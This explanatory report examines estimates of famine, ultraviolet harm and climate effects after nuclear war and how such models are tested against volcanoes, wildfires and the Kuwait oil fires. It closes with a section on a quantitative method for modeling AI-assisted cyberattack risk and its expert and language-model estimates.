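food without trade = food with trade × (domestic production ÷ domestic supply)

A country that grows half of its wheat keeps half of it, while a country that grows twice what it uses doubles its supply.

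The last assumption concerns who eats. Within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 kilocalories a day, which Robock and colleagues describe as the minimum for regular physical activity. Everyone else receives nothing:

people fed = population × (food per person ÷ 1,911)

If a country of 60 million has 1,274 kilocalories per person, it can feed 40 million, and the other 20 million count as starving. This rule lowers the estimated death toll, because equal shares would leave all 60 million underfed. It also assumes that people without food die without trying to take it from others. Robock and colleagues expect them to attack people who have food, which would cause more deaths.

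The table shows the results for a population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries in the study. In these cases, people eat half the grain that now feeds livestock. Xia's team chose these cases because they have the fewest deaths of all the team's cases without trade.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | Without food after two years (millions) |
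|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

Most of the starvation after a war in South Asia would happen elsewhere. In the 37 Tg case, if farmers feed their animals as before, food per person falls by 78% in China but, leaving aside bomb damage, by only 9% in India.

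The estimate of more than 2 billion deaths assumes a larger war than India and Pakistan could easily fight today. It comes from the 37 and 47 Tg cases, which are based on a 2019 projection that the two countries might have 400 to 500 weapons by 2025. The National Academies count about 330, so the 47 Tg case would require more weapons than the two countries have, and the 37 Tg case would require three-quarters of their weapons to explode over urban targets. By the same method, a war with 100 Hiroshima-size weapons would leave 255 million people without food.

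### How far the toll moves

Farm animals eat a large share of the world's maize and soybeans, so the food supply depends heavily on how people use that feed. The table shows how the calories available to people worldwide would change in the second year, compared with 2010.

| Use of livestock feed | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 27 Tg | 37 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals eat it as before | −8% | −24% | −33% | −42% | −49% | −81% |
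| People eat half, animals the rest | +14% | −6% | −17% | −28% | −37% | −77% |
| People eat half, no livestock kept | +6% | −12% | −23% | −33% | −41% | −79% |

The last row is worse than the one above it because half of the feed goes to waste. How feed is used matters most in countries with a lot of livestock. In the 5 Tg case, food per person in the United States falls by 11% if animals eat as before and rises by 71% if people eat half the feed and the country stops exporting food.

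With half of the animal feed going to people, the world has 14% more food after the 5 Tg war than it had in 2010, because the extra grain more than makes up for the harvests lost to the cold. Yet 255 million people have no food, because Xia's team assumed that no country sells food to another. The team also calculated that if trade stopped without any war or cooling, countries could feed 94.8% of their people. The remaining 5.2% of 6.7 billion is about 350 million, more than the death toll of the 5 Tg war.

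The toll of the 47 Tg war also depends on how people use and share food. For the same harvest, the study's figures range from no famine to 2.5 billion deaths. There would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world. Nobody expects them to share so perfectly. In 2020, between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished, even though the world produced more than enough food.

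In the 150 Tg case, though, eating all household waste and half of the animal feed would lower the number without food only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion. The world would still have 71% fewer calories than in 2010, so no way of sharing them could feed everyone.

### Ultraviolet damage

Xia's team did not count the effects of ozone loss, which lets more ultraviolet light through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the deaths from skin cancer. It multiplies the percentage rise in ultraviolet exposure by a factor from earlier statistical studies to get the percentage rise in skin cancer deaths.

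In one existing simulation of the 5 Tg war, UV-B, the part of sunlight that causes most sunburn, rises by about 20% worldwide. In another, which adds chlorine and bromine from burning cities, it rises by up to 55%. The estimates are 5,300 extra skin cancer deaths within 15 years for the first simulation and 9,800 within 10 years for the second. Because the damage to skin lasts for life, the totals grow to about 21,000 and 75,000 over a century. Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000 alone, so even the higher estimate adds only about one ordinary year's deaths over a century.

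Sunburn would affect many more people. The time it takes is the dose that reddens the skin divided by the strength of the UV-B. For fair skin that burns at 325 joules per square metre, the peak after the 5 Tg war shortens it from

325 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 680 seconds to 325 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 480 seconds

or from about 11 minutes to 8. These are averages over the day, and skin burns faster around noon.

A much larger war would at first have the opposite effect. With 150 Tg of soot, UV-B falls by about 90% within six months because the smoke blocks sunlight. It rises to 40% above normal only in years eight and nine. Xu and colleagues therefore find 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years. Like the other estimates, this one uses the population in the year 2000 and assumes that nobody has died in the war or the famine. It also assumes that people spend as much time outdoors as before, which seems unlikely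 in a nuclear winter.

The damage also depends on where the war takes place. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on simulations that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in May 2026. Zhuo's team compared a war between India and Pakistan (5 Tg of soot) with a US-Russian war (16 Tg). The smaller war does more damage to the ozone layer because rising air in the tropics carries the pollution higher and keeps it there longer. Ultraviolet levels increase by up to 30% even in the tropics. "Destroy" in the headline is too strong, since the global ozone loss from 5 Tg is about 25% and 40% in the two simulations that Xu and colleagues used.

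Ultraviolet light could kill far more people by damaging crops than by causing cancer. In one field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, extra UV-B early in the season cut grain yields by 12% to 20%. Shi and colleagues (2025) included UV damage in a maize model and found it could lower annual production by a further 7%, with the worst damage six to eight years after the war. By then harvests would be recovering from the cold, so UV damage would prolong the famine more than deepen it.

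### Could people adapt?

Xia's team assumed that the same crops would be grown in the same fields, and left out greenhouses and new kinds of food. Critics object that hungry people would change what they grow and eat. Jehn wrote the submission to the United Nations with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that develops emergency foods. The proposals include moving crops to warmer regions, farming seaweed, building simple greenhouses and growing edible microbes in tanks. In a 2024 study that Jehn cites, Rivers and colleagues assumed continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation, and concluded that these could prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths. Jehn argues that such measures are physically and technologically possible, and that cooperation and trade are the harder problems.

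Changing crop varieties would not make up for the losses. Shi and colleagues found that maize production falls by as much as 80% after a 150 Tg war, and that planting faster-ripening varieties as temperatures change raises it by 10% over the recovery period. In a year when the harvest is a fifth of normal, a 10% gain would bring it only to 22% of normal, and farmers would first have to get the seeds.

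The other measures depend on industry. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of diets based on emergency foods, treats the state of industry, energy supplies and trade after the war as a major uncertainty. Robock and colleagues doubt that farmers could change crops in time. They expect food reserves to last only a few months, and seeds, fertiliser, labour and the necessary knowledge to be scarce.

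The collapse of trade and infrastructure could also make the famine worse than Xia's team calculated, because their crop model does not include shortages of fuel or fertiliser. Jehn cites an estimate that losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies could cut production by up to 70%, though this partly overlaps with the losses from the climate. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear war could set off failures of water, power and finance far from the explosions. His argument is plausible, but he does not estimate how many more people would die.

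Trade can also fail without any government banning exports. Jehn and colleagues (2025) modeled world trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after a 37 Tg war. Most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their food imports, mainly because harvests failed in the large exporting countries. For a war of that size, assuming no trade is therefore close to the effect of harvest failures alone. The assumption is much harder to defend for 5 Tg, where Jägermeyr and colleagues found that trade and reserves could absorb most of the first year's loss.

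*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, treats a complete end to trade as the worst case. For food alone, losing trade would hurt New Zealand less than most countries, because its people could eat the food it normally exports, whereas a country that imports most of its grain would have no such surplus.

Some adaptation is likely because it needs no plan or new technology. After the eruption of Tambora in 1815, farmers in New England sold livestock they could not feed, and people ate fish they had previously rejected. Using animal feed as human food is a similar change and makes a large difference in the smaller wars. After a 150 Tg war, however, countries would have to build new food industries within about a year, while several of the largest industrial economies were in ruins. The estimate that nobody need starve is best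 read as a limit on what is physically possible.

### Simulated harvests and assumed behaviour

Models calculate the change in harvests, pasture and fish catches. Xia's study assumes how much stored food is used, that trade ends, what share of animal feed people eat, and how each country divides its food. Most of the 150 Tg death toll follows from the simulated harvests, provided that nobody produces large amounts of food in new ways. The tolls for wars in South Asia depend much more on the assumed behaviour, and the figure of 255 million for a 5 Tg war is better understood as an estimate of deaths caused by ending trade than as a forecast for such a war.

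More computing power would help with the climate and crop simulations. Xia's team ran the climate model only once for each case above 5 Tg of soot, and running several crop models on the cases with more soot would show whether the models still agree. Extra computing would not settle whether governments would ban exports. People may hoard food or share it, and the National Academies note that either response would change the outcome. The Academies also found that no existing model can link a particular war to a precise outcome for society.

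## Testing a nuclear winter model without a nuclear war

Nobody can test the whole chain from weapons to famine, so researchers test its links separately, using what Scouras and colleagues call "analogous phenomena". Volcanic eruptions provide good evidence on how the climate responds to particles in the stratosphere, and large wildfires provide fair evidence on how sunlight lifts smoke. There is very little direct evidence on the soot from a burning city. Several leading nuclear winter researchers publicly predicted the effects of the 1991 fires in Kuwait and greatly overestimated them.

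### Volcanic eruptions and the climate response

An explosive eruption can send sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into tiny sulphate particles. These reflect sunlight and cool the surface for several years. Satellites have tracked many eruptions, and the National Academies regard this cooling as well established. Climate models reproduce reasonably well the stratospheric warming that followed the eruptions of El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991, according to *Australian wildfires cause the largest stratospheric warming since Pinatubo* (2022).

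A model that correctly simulates the cooling after Pinatubo can probably handle the loss of sunlight in a 5 Tg war, which is about four times as large as Pinatubo's, but the loss in a 150 Tg war would be 25 times as large as Pinatubo's.

Because sulphate reflects sunlight instead of absorbing it, an eruption can't test how high soot climbs, or how much longer it stays up as a result. For particles from tropical eruptions, the National Academies give an e-folding lifetime of about 2 years, twice the figure that Robock's team used for comparison in 2007. At that rate, it takes

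2 years × ln(10) ≈ 4.6 years

for 90% of the particles to leave. The lifetimes that models calculate for soot, 3.5 to 8.4 years, have no such observations behind them.

Scientists can at least test how fast a model moves air through the stratosphere. They use trace gases such as sulphur hexafluoride to measure how long air has been there. In WACCM, a model used in several nuclear war studies, air in many regions has been in the stratosphere for less time than these measurements show. The National Academies conclude that the model is, if anything, likely to remove smoke too soon.

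The atmospheric bomb tests of the Cold War provide no evidence on soot, because they burned no cities. They did leave radioactive strontium in the stratosphere, and scientists tracked its decline after the testing subsided.

### Wildfire smoke and self-lofting

On 12 August 2017, five thunderstorms formed above wildfires, four in British Columbia and one in Washington State, and carried smoke into the stratosphere within about five hours. *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke* (Peterson, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) estimates from satellite data that the smoke had a mass of 0.1 to 0.3 Tg. That was about ten times the previous record for a single event, and comparable to the first plume of a moderate volcanic eruption.

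The smoke then rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Toon said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that scientists had predicted such a rise in the 1980s, but nobody had observed it before.

In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019), Yu, Toon and colleagues simulated the plume with different shares of soot in 0.3 Tg of smoke. The smoke reached only 18 kilometres with 1% soot and 25 kilometres with 5%, and a share of 2% matched the observations. When they switched off heating by the soot, winds carried the smoke towards the pole and out of the stratosphere.

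The researchers chose the share of soot to match the plume's rise, so that match alone does not validate the model. But other scientists had measured a similar share in the smoke of a 2013 wildfire, and the simulation also agreed with satellite measurements of ozone and water vapour in the plume. Together these results are good evidence that the model calculates self-lofting correctly, at least for a small plume.

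The model did worse on how long the smoke lasted. It gave a lifetime of about 250 days, while the observed lifetime was about 150. After eight months, the share of smoke left would be

model: e^(−240/250) ≈ 38%

observed: e^(−240/150) ≈ 20%

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to chemical reactions that slowly destroy the organic matter, which made up 98% of the smoke. They added such a reaction to the model and adjusted its speed until the modeled decay matched the observations. Soot does not break down this way, so the shorter lifetime may not apply to smoke that is mostly soot. Most nuclear winter studies had left out organic matter on the assumption that it disappears quickly, but in 2017 it lasted for months. Toon said the cooling in a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

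The Australian fires of 2019–20 put more smoke into the stratosphere, about 0.9 Tg according to *Persistent stratospheric warming due to 2019-2020 Australian wildfire smoke*. Other estimates range from 0.4 to 2.1 Tg. Part of the smoke reached 35 kilometres, which surprised scientists. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* (2024) reproduces this climb in a model and attributes it to a spinning mass of air that formed around the heated smoke and helped lift it. A global model with wide cells might miss such a vortex and underestimate how high the smoke rises.

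The table compares both events with the standard regional war.

| Event | Smoke (Tg) | Soot in it (Tg) | Height reached | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2017 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.006 | 23 km | Lifetime of 150 days |
| Australia, 2019–20 | 0.4–2.1 | about 0.02 | 35 km | Stratosphere warmer for over 6 months |
| Regional war, simulated | 5 | 5 | 50 km or more | Lifetime of 6–8.4 years |

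The 5 Tg war would produce more than 200 times as much soot as the Australian smoke contained, and more than 800 times as much as the 2017 plume. Burning cities are typically estimated to produce about 0.05 Tg of soot per weapon, roughly eight times the soot in the 2017 plume, so self-lofting does not need more soot than a single city fire might supply. The wildfires do not test the cooling, however, because the Australian smoke reduced sunlight at the surface by a global average of only 0.32 watts per square metre under clear skies, about a fiftieth of the loss in the war.

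The National Academies write that wildfire smoke has risen from the troposphere into the stratosphere, but Fromm considered this unconfirmed, and the question remains open. The 2017 plume cannot settle it, because thunderstorms had already carried the smoke at least a kilometre into the stratosphere.

The Australian fires do allow a rough estimate of how much smoke gets that high. They released about 175 Tg of carbon. About half of dry plant matter is carbon, and each kilogram burned produces about 18.5 grams of fine particles, so the fires produced

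175 Tg ÷ 0.5 × 0.0185 ≈ 6.5 Tg of smoke

The National Academies committee used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each uncertain number at random many times, and estimated that 28% of the smoke had reached the stratosphere, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Even the 28% is unreliable, because dividing the committee's average for smoke in the stratosphere (1.1 Tg) by its average for all smoke (7.5 Tg) gives only 15%. The higher figure comes partly from random draws in which the fires produced very little smoke.

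In the 2014 simulation by Mills and colleagues, about half of the soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, after rain removed one fifth. The share is lower for the Australian fires, partly because many of them never formed a thundercloud. The committee expects that some fires in a nuclear war wouldn't form one either, for example in suburbs with little fuel.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells and other installations in Kuwait. These fires were a stricter test than the wildfires because scientists made public forecasts before they knew the outcome, whereas they simulated the wildfire smoke afterwards.

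Discover (1992) reports that on 22 January Carl Sagan told American television viewers to expect effects like those of the Tambora eruption, which caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. He thought harvests would fail in South Asia and perhaps in much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sagan, Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen had based their forecast on their nuclear winter research. Turco himself calculated milder effects. Smoke would reach the upper troposphere, cool the Middle East by up to 5 degrees on average, and spread over the hemisphere in a layer too thin to notice. The main worry was that slight cooling over Tibet would stop the Asian monsoon.

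Others expected much smaller effects. Richard Small, who had also modelled the smoke from a Soviet attack on the United States, predicted that most of the smoke from Kuwait would rise only about 3 kilometres. British and German teams forecast local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, some people even expected warming because the fires released so much carbon dioxide.

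Small and the European teams made the most accurate predictions. Kuwait was at times 20 degrees colder than normal (apparently Fahrenheit, or about 11 degrees Celsius), and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the monsoon arrived, and most of the smoke stayed below about 3 kilometres.

Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992), measured the smoke from two aircraft in May and June 1991. Even 1,600 kilometres downwind, they never found it above 6 kilometres, and the stratosphere began at about 13 kilometres. The smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight in its thickest parts, which heated it at a rate of about 25 degrees a day around noon. This heating should have made the smoke rise, and some of it did, but not far.

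They give three reasons. The fires were too weak to push smoke through the layers of stable air low over the Gulf. The smoke was also paler than expected, because soot made up only 15% to 20% of its mass and about 30% was salt from brine that came up with the oil. Finally, the particles took up water easily, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days. The nuclear winter researchers had assumed that oily smoke would repel water.

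A rough calculation shows how weak the fires were. A barrel of oil releases about 6 billion joules, and Kuwait was burning 4.6 million barrels a day:

4,600,000 × 6,000,000,000 J ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 320 billion watts

A city fire of 13 square kilometres that gives off 40,000 watts per square metre releases 520 billion watts. The burning wells in Kuwait together gave off less heat than this, and they were spread over several oil fields. Kuwait is therefore poor evidence that smoke from a firestorm would stay low, though it is better evidence that self-lofting does not reliably lift smoke that starts near the ground in stable air.

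The fires also provided measurements of soot. Nuclear winter calculations at the time assumed that 6% of burning petroleum turns into soot, and that petroleum supplies 34% of all the soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3% to 0.6% in the combined plumes, and 1.6% and 2.8% above two burning pools of oil, which they considered more like the oil fires in a nuclear war. If the average for the pools, 2.2%, is right, total soot falls by

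34% × (1 − 2.2 ÷ 6) ≈ 22%

That is a real correction, but a small one next to the dispute over how much fuel a city holds.

Turco said that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant" because the smoke amounted to less than 1% of what a full nuclear war would produce. This defends the theory's claims about climate well, but it is weaker on smoke, because Turco had used the same methods to estimate how much smoke the wells would produce and how high it would rise.

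### Burned cities

Cities that have burned are the closest precedent, but the records are poor. The National Academies cite an estimate that the smoke over Hamburg in July 1943 reached 9 to 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere began at about 11. For Hiroshima, they cite a photograph taken about three hours after the explosion, and estimates of the smoke's height are uncertain. Robock and colleagues write that large firestorms in Hiroshima, and in San Francisco after the 1906 earthquake, "pumped smoke into the stratosphere", a claim that may be true but is more definite than this evidence supports.

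The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm but the bombing of Nagasaki did not, so a model can't safely assume a firestorm at every target. The fire in Nagasaki covered only a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, probably because of the hills, the firebreaks and a shortage of fuel. Two bombings are too few to estimate how often a modern weapon would cause a firestorm, and building materials and fire safety standards have changed since 1945.

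### Why agreement between models does not test the soot

Robock and colleagues call it remarkable that ModelE and WACCM4 gave similar results for 150 Tg of soot. The agreement makes it less likely that the cooling comes from a mistake in one program. It is not evidence about the amount of soot, because the modellers gave both programs the same amount.

Suppose two models both predict 0.25 degrees of cooling per teragram (Tg) of soot. Given 5 Tg, both predict 1.25 degrees. If the fires in a real war sent up only 1 Tg, the actual cooling would be 0.25 degrees, so both predictions would be 1 degree too large even though the models agree with each other.

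Models can also share errors in the climate calculation, especially when groups use the same program. The National Academies point out that predictions for the ocean rely on a single Earth system model.

### The National Academies' verdict

The US Congress asked for the National Academies' study in its defence authorization act for 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, paid for it. In the first phase, the committee used classified information to examine how modellers estimate the smoke. The second phase was unclassified and covered the whole chain, from the choice of weapons to the effects on society.

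The committee ran no models, so its report contains no estimate of cooling or deaths for any of its four wars. Ross notes that the committee mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. It was too cautious about the plume simulations, because the evidence that moisture lifts smoke is strong enough to support a judgement.

The National Academies call the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", but found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and the human response. The evidence from volcanoes and wildfires fits this verdict. The committee calls it a paradox for governments that the need for policy is greatest where knowledge is weakest.

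Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the message at the launch was to study the "realm of possible outcomes" more and extreme cases less. That is sensible for choosing war scenarios, but dropping the extreme cases would be a mistake because they account for most of the possible deaths.

The committee's main recommendation is a series of linked model intercomparisons, based on the projects that compare climate models. Military experts would first agree on a set of war scenarios. Fire scientists would then run their models on the same targets, and plume modellers would use the resulting fires. Climate modellers would use the resulting range of smoke amounts and heights, and crop and food modellers would use the resulting range of climates. Each group would pass on a low and a high case so that the next group could test its models on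 fixed inputs.

This would show at which step the models disagree, and it would force the Los Alamos, Livermore and university groups to burn the same city. It is less suited to producing a final range. Suppose that three steps in a row are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction. Taking the extreme at every step gives

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the range at the same level of confidence is only

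3^√3 ≈ 6.7

in either direction. To report the narrower range, the groups would have to pass on probabilities as well as limits. They would also need new measurements, which the committee recommends, because fire models that all lack data on urban fuel could agree and still be wrong.

### The United Nations panel

The National Academies want US agencies to coordinate and support the intercomparisons, but some of those agencies have shown little interest in the university research. In 2023 Robock and colleagues wrote that they had been unable to get funding for further work from the Departments of Energy and Defense. A project at a research institute in Austria is already moving in the recommended direction. Ross describes it as an effort to estimate food shortages after a nuclear war, as part of an international crop modelling initiative.

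In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The report will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. The panel's mandate ranges from physics to public health and economics, and includes radiation, which Congress had left out of the National Academies' study. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026.

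According to The Japan Times, one of the panel's deputy chairs, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bombing, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". That goes beyond the published estimates. Even in the 150 Tg case of Xia and colleagues, about a billion people would still have food after two years. The panel's working groups are examining existing papers as part of their research, so they will probably face the same lack of measurements of soot from modern cities as the National Academies did.

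## Building a scenario model of an AI catastrophe

A modeller of AI risk has no physical equations to solve, so they write down a path to harm, estimate a number for each part of it and multiply the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for doing this, which researchers at the AI safety organisation SaferAI adapted from nuclear safety and other high-risk industries. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They measured harm in dollars, and most of these attacks would fall far short of a catastrophe, but a modeller could use the same steps for an attack that kills people.

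### Choosing the scenarios

The modeller first decides which attacks to model, describing each by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Standard lists of each give 560 combinations, so the modeller drops implausible ones, such as hobby hackers attacking a well-guarded military target, and keeps those that were common in the past or that AI seems likely to help.

Murray and colleagues ended up with nine scenarios, which range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on other governments. The scenarios in between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

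Choosing by past frequency favours familiar attacks. The method paper accepts this bias because it covers only the next 12 months, and new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of next year's losses. That is sensible for ordinary cybercrime but much less so for catastrophes, since the worst of them have no past frequency. Jackson and colleagues report a related concern, raised at a workshop of 22 experts, that a handful of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so the total may be only a lower bound.

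### Frequency, probability and harm

In the second step, the modeller splits each scenario into parameters. The basic formula is

risk per year = frequency × probability of success × harm

For an attack, the frequency is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes in a year. Take an invented case with 50 attackers, 4 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success:

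50 × 4 × 0.05 × $10 million = $100 million a year

Now suppose that AI draws in 10 more attackers, lets each make 5 attempts, raises the chance of success to 8% and the damage to $12 million:

60 × 5 × 0.08 × $12 million = $288 million a year

The total almost triples even though no input rises by more than 60%, because 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.88. The difference of $188 million is the uplift, the part of the risk that comes from attackers having AI. If AI changed only the chance of success, the total would be $160 million, and modest mistakes about the other three inputs would account for most of the estimated uplift.

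To find out how much each input contributes, Murray and colleagues compare logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. In the invented case, the share of the higher success rate is

ln(1.6) ÷ ln(2.88) ≈ 44%

The extra attempts account for 21%, and the extra attackers and the extra damage for 17% each.

The chance of success usually needs to be split further. The cyber study does this with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. If an attack needs several steps to succeed, their probabilities multiply. Three steps at 37% each give 0.37³ ≈ 5%, and three at 43% give 0.43³ ≈ 8%. An AI system that adds six percentage points to each step would therefore be enough to raise the chance of success from 5% to 8%, as in the invented case.

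Where either of two independent routes will do, the modeller multiplies the chances of failure. With routes that work 20% and 30% of the time, the attacker gets through in

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%

of attempts. The method has no term for routes that the modeller forgot, although its developers acknowledge that such a term would normally belong there. Every forgotten route makes the estimate too low.

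How finely to split a scenario into steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to match to tests of AI skills, and experts can estimate their probabilities more easily. But an expert who is asked only whether a state could break into a network may draw on cases that a list of steps would leave out. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate separate steps, so multiplying their estimates may give a probability that does not correspond to any attack they had in mind.

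### The risk without AI

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. For cyberattacks, the modellers take past rates from police reports, security companies and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. They tested one reviewer by sending him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and the false values may have been easy to spot.

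The data are poor even for cybercrime, where attacks happen every day. Criminals publicise their successful attacks but not their failed ones, and victims often hide both. The baseline figures also have to come from before most attackers used AI, and that time is getting further away.

Other dangers are even harder to model. A loss of control over an AI system has no baseline, because it cannot happen without AI. For biological attacks, the lack of recent cases limits how high the rate can be, but only loosely. If the chance of a given kind of epidemic were 10% a year, the probability of 30 years without one would be 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%, so a rate that high is unlikely if 30 such years have passed. But the probability would be 86% at 0.5% a year and 94% at 0.2% a year, so 30 years without an epidemic barely help to distinguish these two rates, though one is two and a half times the other.

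### From a test score to uplift

In the fourth step, the modeller picks indicators of what an AI system can do. The most direct evidence would come from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI. These studies are expensive, and their results go out of date when the next system arrives. The method therefore relies on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks that anyone can run cheaply on a new system.

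Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. In their October 2025 simulations, the researchers put the best AI systems at 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters for fraudulent emails and many other ways into a network.

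The fifth step links the score to the parameters. The modeller ranks the tasks by difficulty and picks about five of them. For each one, experts assume it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate how often a given group with full access to that system would succeed at a given step in the scenario. The modeller joins these estimates into a curve from test score to probability, which can be reused when a better system appears.

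This curve has the same role as the equations of motion in a climate model, but it is based entirely on expert judgement. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten parameters to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert has to supply 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, and then revise them after a discussion. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

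### Combining the estimates

The last step combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the program picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's ranges, because someone who is pessimistic about one parameter may well be pessimistic about the rest.

The ranges affect the average as well as the spread. For quantities such as damage, the method uses a curve whose mean is

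mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that an expert's best guess for the damage per attack is $10 million, and that the curve runs from $2 million to $60 million. The mean is then (2 + 40 + 60) ÷ 6 = $17 million. Using this mean instead of the best guess in the first invented sum raises the yearly risk from $100 million to $170 million, so multiplying best guesses would understate the risk here.

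Building a scenario model is limited by the time of people who understand both AI and the danger in question. As with the soot formula, computing power is not a constraint, because an ordinary laptop can do a million runs in seconds.

The result is also easy to misread, because the simulation varies what experts believe about the average yearly harm but not how much the harm would vary from year to year. An average of $100 million a year could mean ten attacks costing $10 million each, or a 1% chance of a single attack costing $10 billion. The method cannot distinguish between these cases, and the second is the one that matters for catastrophe. Its developers recommend modelling such extreme losses separately. Otherwise, the method cannot really give the probability that yearly damage exceeds a certain amount, which was its aim.

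### What the cyber study found

Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the model's uplift values for implausible ones.

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for fraudulent emails, though that result is based on two benchmarks that don't test deception. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a great deal since the study, so these higher estimates are probably more relevant today. No single parameter drove the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently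 help either amateurs or experts more.

The estimates depend heavily on whether human experts or a language model makes them. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the language model's. If the human experts are right and the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are far too low, but the experts may be wrong.

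The human results also have a long upper tail. A few very high values pull the mean above more than three-quarters of the simulated values. The humans became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the language model did not. It sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable system, which makes little sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the harm fell below the baseline. The reason given in the language model's output was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the drop seems to be an artefact of the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the mean under the formula above. If the baseline range for damage is $2 million to $60 million around a best guess of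 $10 million, and the new range is $5 million to $15 million around the same guess, the mean falls from $17 million to $10 million, which lowers the estimated harm by 41%.

However, the study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, without safeguards, and that defences do not improve. Both assumptions raise its estimate of the risk. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can raise the risk through several small gains at once, but it provides little evidence of how large the increase is.

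### Bayesian networks

The multiplication so far treats the inputs as mostly independent, but they are often correlated. A skilled attacker is better at every step, and an AI system that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows how uncertain factors depend on one another. Each node stands for one factor, such as the attacker's skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

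Suppose that an attack has two steps and that attackers succeed at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack works 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Now suppose instead that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the whole attack works in

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

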